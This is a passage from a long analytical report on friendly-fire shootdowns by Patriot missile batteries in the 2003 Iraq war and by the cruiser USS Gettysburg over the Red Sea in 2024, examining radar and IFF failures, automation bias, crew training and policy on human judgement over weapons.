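If both radars are equally far from the aircraft and the other radar sends its pulse 100 microseconds later, the aircraft appears 15 kilometres too far away. If that gap then shrinks by 7 microseconds every second, the false object seems to approach about 1,050 metres per second faster than the aircraft. This difference is roughly three times the speed of sound, which Riggs gives as the top speed of the Iraqi missiles. These timings are invented, but they show that a small drift in timing between two radars could make a jet look like a missile.

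If this hypothesis is right, adding batteries could create false tracks as well as appear to confirm them. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. However, radars in different places would usually misplace the same aircraft by different amounts, so if both batteries had put the missile at exactly the same point, this would have been some evidence that it was real. Neither Hawley nor the press reports of Central Command's summary give the point where each battery placed it.

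Postol's idea might also reconcile two accounts of the error. In Hawley's account, the missile track was false and White's jet happened to be nearby, while Central Command's account was that the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. A wrongly timed echo from White's jet would produce a track with a false distance and speed that still came from a real aircraft in roughly the same direction.

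Riggs's sources said the command centre's screens also showed a second, unknown target. It could have been White's jet, shown beside a false track, or equally the other F/A-18, which another battery saw as an unknown before its symbol changed to that of a ballistic missile.

The evidence may never settle the matter. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, and the Defense Science Board found that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. According to The Washington Post, the summary Central Command released did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. However, a reader of Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* said that White's father had put a copy of the accident report on a web page.

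### The dispute over blame

In the Tornado case, Central Command had found that the crew followed existing procedures. This time it found that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", according to the summary quoted by NBC News Clone, but the summary does not name the procedures. The violation may have concerned the second look itself, if the rules required a further check before launchers left standby, but the published wording is too brief to show this.

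An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board faulted the director for not terminating the engagement after launch, when it thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, judging a past decision as if its outcome had been easier to foresee than it was.

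Some evidence supported the board's view. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and Riggs's sources described a console tab that would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, probably saved the second F/A-18 by checking such data. Its crew saw the jet's symbol change to that of a ballistic missile and received orders to launch, but the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

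But Alpha was further to the rear and had more time. If White's father was right about the ten seconds, the tactical director had less than that to notice a launch he had not intended, find the data, judge it and order an abort. He also could not rule out that stopping the interceptors would let a chemical warhead fall on Echo Battery. An abort under those conditions is a weak safeguard, and Hawley's objection seems right about the period after launch. The order itself deserves more criticism, because it came before anyone had checked the speed, though the tactical director's mistake was reasonable if he believed he was only making the launchers available.

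The recommendation may not have led to any punishment. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". General John Abizaid, who headed the command, had asked for a review of the findings, so her later statement is compatible with the board's recommendation. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. White's widow sued the manufacturer, Raytheon, in 2007, according to a Reuters report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*.

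### Losing the authority to fire

Echo Battery's crew immediately became more cautious. Riggs's sources said that the next day, after the battery had lost contact with the command centre, its radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had the authority to shoot in that situation but did not, because they did not trust the system enough. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

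The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units and, as Hawley describes it, then barred them from engaging, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Unlike standby, this rule placed the hold on the decision to fire and required agreement from someone outside the battery who had access to other information about the airspace.

Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get an answer from a distant headquarters, and concludes that the order "took Patriot out of the fight". A confirmation step that regularly takes too long has the same effect as switching the defence off, even though every shot is still formally possible.

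Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stopped using the system until it knew why Patriots were shooting down friendly planes. Patriots had killed three allied airmen in two weeks, and coalition pilots had begun to treat the batteries as a threat.

A rough calculation shows what the restriction put at risk. Suppose that Patriots would have killed three more airmen without it, that it prevents all three deaths, and that one more Iraqi missile is coming, which will kill 30 people if nobody intercepts it. The restriction then breaks even only if:

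chance that approval comes too late × 30 deaths = 3 deaths

Approval would have to arrive in time in nine cases out of ten, assuming the interceptor works. If the missile would kill only six people, approval in half the cases would be enough. The expected number of missiles matters just as much. Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles and chose not to engage another six because of where they were likely to land. All nine engagements must have come before the restriction, because Hawley records no Patriot launches after it. In early April, commanders therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

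No further attacks came that Patriot needed to shoot at, which Hawley puts down to luck. Calling the restriction harmless for that reason would be another case of hindsight bias, because the commanders who imposed it could not have known that the attacks were over.

An exemption for ballistic missiles would have removed the delay, but it would also have covered the error that killed White, because the software had classified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. To avoid both problems, someone would have needed to check the classification within the few seconds available, using information such as the target's speed. The Air Force kept the restriction instead. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

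## Why Patriot crews trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the US Army's air defence school, sent an email about the two shootdowns. He described a Patriot operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make people vigilant at the right time. The email reached the Army Research Laboratory. Hawley, who had studied Patriot since before the Army fielded it, led the inquiry that followed, the Patriot Vigilance project.

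### The inquiry and the 18 per cent figure

According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate over the summer and autumn of 2004. They briefed Vane that October. Vane wanted them to explain how air defence units had reached a point where friendly-fire shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct the incidents again.

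The team therefore started from Vane's impression that operators lacked vigilance and had an "absolute trust in automation", and looked for the causes of both. Hawley describes no comparison between units that trusted Patriot more and units that trusted it less, and does not say that the team interviewed the crews who fired. Hawley also had a stake in the answer, having warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. The team gave a well-informed account of plausible causes but did not measure how much each one contributed.

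Vane asked for the inquiry because US Patriot units had shot down friendly aircraft in 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. The other nine stopped ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, counts three friendly fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. The third is the F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar. No Patriot fired then, so 18 per cent is the better figure for Patriot's own shots.

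But the figure is the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft, so it depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had stopped 90 missiles and made the same two errors, the share would have been about 2 per cent, with the same number of airmen dead. The figure is also based on only eleven cases, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

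The total also combines two kinds of target. In that war, Patriot units fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles, nine of which were real, and at one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. All the correct engagements were therefore against ballistic missiles, but a crew taught simply to trust "the system" would have had no reason to treat an anti-radiation missile symbol differently.

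### What the designers left to the crews

Hawley's explanation begins with what the human factors literature calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated functions and expected operators to handle whatever the software could not. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether a person could reasonably do them, or how to train someone for them. They also did not work out how reliable the equipment and its crew would be together.

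The operators' most important remaining task was to notice when the software had misclassified a track, which a series of operational tests had shown it sometimes did. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for this weakness, but nobody tested the assumption.

Software upgrades did not fully stop Patriot from mistaking aircraft for missiles. Operator training and procedures did not cover the problem, and developers looked for better classification technology instead. Crews went on believing that the system would not make this mistake, which made them poor safeguards against it.

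The 1991 Gulf War strengthened the belief. Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, although critics including Postol later disputed how many it had stopped. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown little about how Patriot handled friendly aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot had close calls with friendly aircraft while in automatic mode during the war, but nobody was shot down, and the Army came home "very full of itself". It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. The apparent success also encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question.

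Training reinforced this trust. Units practised fighting an air battle much as they practised setting up the equipment, by mastering a routine. A crew could pass every evaluation and believe it was ready for combat without ever having had to decide whether a symbol on the screen was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Personnel practices also put inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion's command centre, where crews were best able to question a classification.

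Hawley argues that these conditions had made crews prone to automation bias by the time the war began. Even a conscientious soldier who had learned the drills, passed the tests and never heard of a misclassification would have had good reason to trust what the screen showed.

### Decisions made years before the war

Hawley therefore warns against placing too much blame on the crews, who largely did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley traces their shortcomings to earlier decisions by concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders. Each Patriot upgrade also moved operators a little further from controlling the system towards supervising it, while the Army's training and staffing stayed much the same.

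In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what research about automation implied for air defence. He urged system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode, but did not persuade them. After the shootdowns, a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is generous, since Hawley says that researchers can predict the kinds of error automation will cause but are very poor at predicting when or how often. Still, the Army had access to the relevant research 11 years before the shootdowns, so the charge is not entirely hindsight.

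The Army had a programme for such problems called MANPRINT, which began in the mid-1980s and was meant to make equipment, staffing and training suit the people who would use them. When Hawley's team reviewed about 20 years of its work on Patriot, they found that assessors had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, as if operators still ran the system by hand. Tests had begun to show problems that later appeared in combat, but officials dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

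Army procedure made it easy to leave training problems unfixed. Before releasing new equipment, a programme manager had to produce a plan for correcting its faults, and an independent evaluator monitored the plan. But if a test showed that soldiers could not use the equipment properly, the evaluator could tell the training commands but had no authority to make them respond. Hawley, a human factors specialist, includes his own profession among those who failed, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as blaming everyone else.

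*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors typically work through requirements, design, development and testing in sequence, so by the time soldiers try the product, changing its basic design is slow and expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

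The study argues against treating the Patriot shootdowns simply as "normal accidents", failures that become unavoidable when a system's parts interact quickly and in ways that nobody can fully foresee. The weakness of Patriot's IFF was well known before the war, so it was both foreseeable and avoidable. But the study accepts that the false tracks created by neighbouring radars, which may have led to the F/A-18's loss, fit the theory better. Involving soldiers earlier in design would probably have done more to fix the IFF weakness than to prevent the false tracks.

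Alpha Battery's officers probably saved the second F/A-18, even though they had the same Army training. This suggests that individual judgement could prevent a shootdown when there was time for it, but an Army with 60 batteries deployed could not rely on every crew to develop that judgement despite its training.

### Experiments on trusting a machine

Hawley's inquiry had no control group, so experiments are useful for checking whether reliable machines make people miss or discount contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task that included monitoring gauges. Some students had a computer aid that drew attention to events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

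When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases. Both forms of automation bias therefore appeared in people who had accurate information in front of them and no commander urging them to trust the machine.

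*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an initial answer. Some then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

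If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short course could leave a crew more dependent on the machine than no course would. That would support Hawley's insistence on real expertise. But the survey respondents were members of the public who risked neither a missile strike nor a court martial, and general knowledge of AI differs from knowing when a particular radar goes wrong.

Professional knowledge does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent on average, against about 85 per cent for those given unaltered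 advice. The trial was small and used a model that is now old, but the participants were qualified to spot the errors and were free to ignore the advice.

These experiments make Hawley's explanation more plausible, though they fit the two shootdowns imperfectly. Skitka's students could check a correct gauge, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable source. Scepticism might have made the crew wait, but they still would not have known what the track was. In the F/A-18 case, speed data was available, but trust explains why the tactical director prepared for a launch without explaining why the preparation led to a shot.

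Trust alone also can't explain why some engagements were errors, because crews presumably trusted the classification in the nine correct engagements too. It better explains why a software error went uncorrected. How much it mattered in each case depends on whether the crew had any other information to use.

### Human control in law and in practice

In 2017 Hawley summarised 35 years of experience with Patriot by calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The claim concerns what the crew's approval adds. Approval changes the odds that a target is real just as a second battery's report does:

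odds after approval = odds before approval × (chance the crew approve a real target ÷ chance they approve a false one)

A crew that approves everything approves real and false missiles at the same rate, so its approval doesn't change the software's odds that a target is real. Suppose a better crew approves 95 per cent of real missiles and 20 per cent of false ones. With these invented figures, its approval multiplies the odds by nearly five. An inspector who checked only whether a person had authorised each shot could not tell the two crews apart.

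Hawley complains that official rules also did not draw this distinction well. For about 20 years, air defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems, because officials could claim to meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls.

The statute that Hawley cites is narrower than that requirement. It covers defences against ballistic missiles early in their flight, whereas Patriot intercepts them near the end. It requires an "affirmative human decision" before those defences fire, which amounts to a confirmation step. Patriot's automatic mode would not meet that standard for each shot, though an official could still argue that switching the mode on was the affirmative decision.

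Current Pentagon policy leaves a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 edition and requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the directive still requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

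One argument for leaving "appropriate" open is that a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles cannot give each one the attention that a lone unidentified aircraft deserves. A single standard would be too strict for the missiles or too lax for the aircraft. But somebody still needs to specify what a flexible standard requires for a given weapon in a given role. Otherwise a crew like the one that shot down the Tornado could meet it, because a person exercised some judgement in approving the shot.

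The wording quoted above comes from the directive's 2023 edition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the danger to American and allied personnel from a rapid rewrite, and asked what would offset the risk if the new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. Patriot's history gives grounds for the concern about testing, because tests had revealed the misclassification problem and the Army fielded the system without fixing it.

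A Senate panel has approved a bill that would spell out more of what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate monitoring data, include a fail-safe route to manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Patriot already allowed supervision and intervention in 2003. The requirements for data and records would have added more, because the battery in Kuwait was isolated and the recorders in the F/A-18 case did not work. However, all these requirements apply to the weapon, and a crew trained only in drills could still approve whatever the system proposed.

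Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon fires. It cites Patriot as evidence, saying the Tornado crew had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. Hawley said the engagement decision alone took under ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about one minute. By the British figure, the Patriot crew had 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot in its missile defence role. The group acknowledges that time is not enough without training and a display that shows the basis for the machine's recommendation.

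### Remedies and recurring errors

Hawley's team gave Vane two main recommendations. The Army should redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the automated system, made the final firing decisions, and it should develop more expert crews. A month later the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. In the extracts Hawley quotes, it called for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" that would give operators awareness and control of an engagement. It also called for training in confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", so that crews could not succeed by repeating a drill.

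The two recommendations depend on each other. More operator control would only give an untrained crew more chances to approve an error, and even a well-trained crew could do little in an automatic mode with few opportunities to intervene.

One of the Army's first changes was to set up a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. The centre was meant to give the decision to fire to people with more information than two soldiers in a van. An operational test in 2006 was intended to show whether it could provide that information quickly enough to be useful against ballistic missiles. The test also covered a new software version designed to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq.

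In the test, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as dropped tracks or lost network connections, were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley does not give a count, so we cannot tell whether the rate had improved since 2003. In training before the test, trainers completed the scheduled events without bringing crews up to the required performance, and test staff rewrote some events to work around what the crews could not do.

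Hawley points out that testers can't tell a fault in the system from a lack of skill if they haven't established how competent the participants are. The 2006 test is therefore poor evidence about whether the new software was better. It is better evidence about the Army's training, because the same kinds of preparation produced the same kinds of error even after the shootdowns had shown the consequences. Army evaluators concluded that the new version needed better-trained operators than the Army's training standard produced, but those who requested its release mostly ignored the human performance problems.

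By 2017 Hawley saw some improvement. The Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right and had added oversight to the firing process. Instructors now encouraged trainees to question the system and taught them how to confirm or reject its classifications. This addressed the old culture, because soldiers who have learned to trust the system without question need both permission to doubt it and a way to check it.

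But courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley again gives no numbers, but this pattern is what one would expect if crews had practiced for the 2003 incidents without getting much better at handling unfamiliar situations.

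Hawley had also become less confident that training could solve the problem. People are bad at watching for rare failures over long periods, and he now questioned what "adequately trained" could mean for somebody supervising such a system. He considered reliable supervision of complex automation to be, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". If so, training can reduce errors but should not be used to justify a design that depends on a person catching them.

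### The cost of too little trust

A crew can also doubt the machine too much. Hawley supports a high level of automation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insist on handling each decision could be overwhelmed. Too much doubt could have prevented any of the nine successful engagements in 2003, since each began with a classification that the crew could have rejected.

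Hypothetical crews can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each crew faces the targets that Patriot units fired on in 2003, which were nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft carrying three people in total. Suppose also that every shot a crew approves hits its target.

| Crew | Share of real missiles approved | Share of friendly aircraft approved | Airmen killed, on average | Missiles let through, on average |
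|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Question the system with some skill | 95% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Distrust the system | 50% | 5% | 0.15 | 4.5 |

The skilled crew save an average of 2.4 more airmen than the crew who approve everything. That is a net gain in lives only if each missile the skilled crew let through kills fewer than about five people. For the distrustful crew, the limit is less than one death per missile.

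A missile can do far more harm than that. In February 1991 a Scud struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* explains that the failure came from a software timing error that grew when the computer ran for a long time without a restart, so distrust played no part. But the deaths show how many people could die if a crew wrongly rejected a warning. If each missile killed 28 people, the skilled crew in the table would save lives overall only if it rejected no more than about one real missile in 100.

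Few missiles are that deadly, and a commander would weigh the threat at the time. The calculation still shows why telling crews to be more suspicious is not enough. Crews need to be able to tell real targets from false ones, which takes information as well as skill. Hawley recommends that crews build trust gradually, by learning from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs a closer look. In 2003 that would have meant acting more readily on a ballistic missile track and being much more suspicious of a lone anti-radiation missile symbol on a friendly return route.

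## The F/A-18 shot down by USS Gettysburg in December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea because its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship destroyed one jet, narrowly missed the other and targeted a third. Gettysburg uses Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, which combines radars, computers and missile controls to defend a fleet. The crew run the air battle from the combat information centre, which the Army's new fire coordination centre resembled.

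Nobody died in the shootdown. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation on 4 December 2025. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, U.S. Fleet Forces Command (2025) blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the ships and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Press accounts quote much more of the 152-page investigation but differ on several details.

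### From the Houthi attack to the third target

Gettysburg ran air defence for a strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had come to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed rebel movement in Yemen. According to Marine Corps Times, Houthi forces had tried to engage the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023.

Marine Corps Times writes that Truman arrived ten days before the shootdown and Gettysburg four days after Truman, on 18 December. These figures conflict, because the 18 December date would put Truman's arrival only about a week before the shootdown. A week also matches the investigators' wording, as quoted in Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. Either way, Gettysburg had arrived only about three days before the shootdown.

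The carrier launched air strikes on Yemen around 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December. The Houthis responded sooner than expected. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

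Gettysburg's crew had better reason to expect a missile than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who feared a type of weapon that Iraq never fired. Gettysburg had been fending off missiles and drones shortly before the shootdown, and Business Insider reports some confusion over whether the attack had ended.

At 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), Gettysburg launched an SM-2 surface-to-air missile at a jet that was approaching the carrier to land after refuelling other aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the pilot at first thought the missile was chasing a Houthi drone or cruise missile. Then the SM-2 changed course towards the jet. The pilot and weapons officer ejected just before it hit, and one suffered minor injuries.

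The ship fired again 92 seconds later, at a jet that the tanker had just refuelled, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025). The jet's crew had seen the first explosion and considered ejecting, but used their afterburners to try to outrun the missile. They saw its motor burn out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water.

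The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports instead that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. If so, somebody on Gettysburg recognised the mistake soon after the second launch. The aircrew's account doesn't imply this, since a missile that has run out of thrust can miss without any action by the ship. Both accounts could be right if the ship stopped guiding the missile late in its flight.

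Gettysburg then nearly fired on a third jet, but somebody aboard yelled "abort".

### How the evidence of friendly aircraft disappeared

The crew had several ways to recognise a returning jet. The investigation, as The War Zone and Marine Corps Times report it, describes problems with all of them:

| Source of information | What it could normally show | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults in the ship's system |
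| Link 16, a data network | The position and identity that each friendly aircraft reports | Repeated outages, and a fault affecting these reports |
| The ship's main radar | An unbroken track of the jet's return | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed |
| An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | A second view of the same airspace | Problems with the aircraft's radar |
| The flight plan | Which jets were still in the air | Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike, and not every unit received the air defence briefing |

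The longest Link 16 outage that night ran from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the first shot, so it can't by itself explain why the jets had no friendly label at 11.25. Investigators also listed a fault in the part of Link 16 that reports each participant's position and identity. With that fault, the network could run without providing this information. The network's return may have reassured the crew, since investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

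The reduced radar coverage, which lasted until shortly before the shots, may have added to the confusion. When coverage returns, the crew have less tracking history for a jet that reappears than for one they have followed all the way home.

IFF failed in ways that were hard to notice. Crew members described out-of-date IFF information on the display and missing replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. At other times the system did not match IFF information to the tracks that the ships shared. These problems were frequent, and several people aboard knew about them, but the watch team on duty did not know that IFF was failing that night. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift had changed while the jets were returning.

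The jets appeared on the crew's screens as unknown, which was defensible because a missing IFF reply should leave an aircraft unknown. The crew erred by treating an unknown track as a cruise missile, despite what investigators called "multiple data points" showing that the aircraft were friendly.

How much a missing reply reveals about an aircraft depends on whether the ship's own equipment is working. As with Patriot, silence is weaker evidence of an enemy the more often friends seem silent, and a fault on the ship makes them seem silent more often:

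chance that a friend seems silent = chance that the ship's IFF is down + (chance that it works × chance that the aircraft's transponder is silent)

Suppose again that one friendly transponder in 100 fails to reply and that an enemy never replies. With these invented figures, the results are:

| Chance that the ship's IFF is down | Chance that a friend seems silent | Silence multiplies the odds of hostile by |
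|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10.9% | about 9 |
| 50% | 50.5% | about 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

A crew who believe their IFF works will treat the lack of a reply as strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If the equipment is down, the lack of a reply isn't evidence either way. The same applies to Link 16. A jet missing from both systems looks doubly suspicious to a crew who think both are working, but faults in both of the ship's systems would produce the same picture.

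In Kuwait, the faulty transponder was on the Tornado and affected the identification of only that aircraft, but a fault on the ship can affect every friendly aircraft in range. A complete failure would be fairly easy to spot because all the friendly replies would vanish together. With an intermittent fault, the ship still identifies some friendly aircraft correctly, so the system seems to be working and the others look more suspicious.

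The crew could have tested their IFF by querying an aircraft they knew to be friendly, such as the helicopter landing on their deck. One check might have missed an intermittent fault, but repeated checks would have been more likely to reveal it. A display could also have shown "no reply" and "IFF not working" as different conditions.

People watching from Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, a mistake neither measure would have corrected. Someone certain of that will conclude that a track is hostile or false, however little they trust IFF. This belief probably did as much damage as the technical faults. The carrier's crew knew which of its jets had landed, so asking them could have corrected the mistake.

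Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. According to published accounts, the crew trusted Aegis to label friendly aircraft and drew the wrong conclusion when it did not. This is the form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the system fails to flag it. The accounts do not report that Aegis recommended either shot or classified the jets as missiles, whereas Patriot crews had trusted a classification that their software produced.

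The ship's modern equipment may have encouraged this. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* describes the shootdown as puzzling because Gettysburg had one of the most up-to-date Aegis systems in service, far more advanced than the one on USS Vincennes in 1988. But a missing label seems more significant when a system normally labels friends reliably.

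### Why nobody corrected the captain

In the US Navy, forceful backup means speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, and persisting until they deal with it. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a stronger finding, that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This and the finding that the watch team on Gettysburg did not know about the IFF failure can both be true, because the group as a whole could have had enough information without any one team having it. The carrier's crew knew about its jets, some of the cruiser's crew knew about the IFF faults, and the captain knew that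 the strike jets had new tasks.

The team could give the captain useful backup only if they knew something he did not. If they too believed that IFF was working and that every jet had landed, they had little reason to object. Junior sailors needed a proper handover from the previous shift and an accurate list of aircraft still in the air, so encouraging them to be bolder would not have been enough.

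The other ships might have given Gettysburg better information, but it had spent little time with them. According to Marine Corps Times, the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. Investigators quoted by The War Zone found that Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, which means it was away for about 84 per cent of them. The two figures probably cover different periods. If so, the ships had trained together more at the start of the deployment and were badly out of practice by December. About half of the seven days may have been after Gettysburg reached the Red Sea, when the group was already preparing for combat or fighting.

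Earlier joint training had also been rushed. One strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," and wanted a group exercise longer than two days. Staff had worked through a list of tasks without time to try another method when something failed. Hawley had made much the same criticism of Patriot training.

Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that Gettysburg's captain, the air defence commander and the strike group's staff were not communicating effectively or helping to prevent confusion. The cruiser's role may have made it even harder to correct the mistake. Other ships depended on Gettysburg to run air defence, so when it reported a cruise missile, their crews could easily have assumed that it had the best picture of the airspace.

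Fatigue probably contributed too. WVTF reports that some people on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours. The investigators thought that physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the watch team to follow events. The long hours are consistent with the account of a recent shift change, since some people could have stayed at their posts while others handed over.

### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

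The strike group's staff had their first sign of trouble at 11.25, the same minute as the first launch, when the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, where there had supposedly been an enemy cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly fire situation, but commanders realised what was happening too late for it to save the first jet. Word of a possible friendly fire incident spread, but investigators found that the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, did not order any kind of halt for "almost five minutes" after the first report of an engagement.

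An order could have prevented the second launch only if:

time to recognise the error + time to give the order + time for the ship to hear and obey < 92 seconds

Five minutes is more than three times as long, so if Gettysburg had kept firing at the same pace, it could have launched a third and a fourth missile before anyone ordered a halt.

The investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Ninety-two seconds is little time to learn of an error, overrule a ship's captain and get an order through, but the whole decision in the Tornado case took about one minute, and here the legal officer had apparently seen contrary evidence before the second launch. It is less clear whether the radio call came in time, because the published accounts do not give its exact time. The criticism of the admiral is therefore strongest if the legal officer's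 observation reached someone with the authority to act on it.

In US military usage, "cease fire" only stops new launches, while "hold fire" also applies to missiles in flight. Even just after the second launch, an order to hold fire might have protected the second jet without relying on the missile to miss.

Stopping all fire during an attack is risky because a real cruise missile could get through, which may explain some of the hesitation. But the battle watch captain could have ordered Gettysburg to break off a single engagement, leaving the ship free to fire at other targets. Even a general halt could have been brief, lasting only until somebody checked which jets were still in the air.

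Calls to cease fire went out, but The War Zone reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear them. If the crew did not hear a call, a clearer channel or an alarm in the combat information centre might help. If they heard it and kept firing, they may not have realised that it concerned their own shots, since there was confusion about what Gettysburg was firing at. "Stop shooting at us" did not identify the firing ship or the aircraft under fire, so a crew who believed they were engaging cruise missiles could have thought the message was meant for someone else.

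Someone inside the ship prevented a third shot by shouting "abort", which shows that people could still stop an engagement that night. Because the shout came from on board, it did not have to go through the strike group's staff or over a busy radio circuit. The published accounts do not identify who shouted or explain what that person had noticed.

### The finding against the captain and the fault in the software

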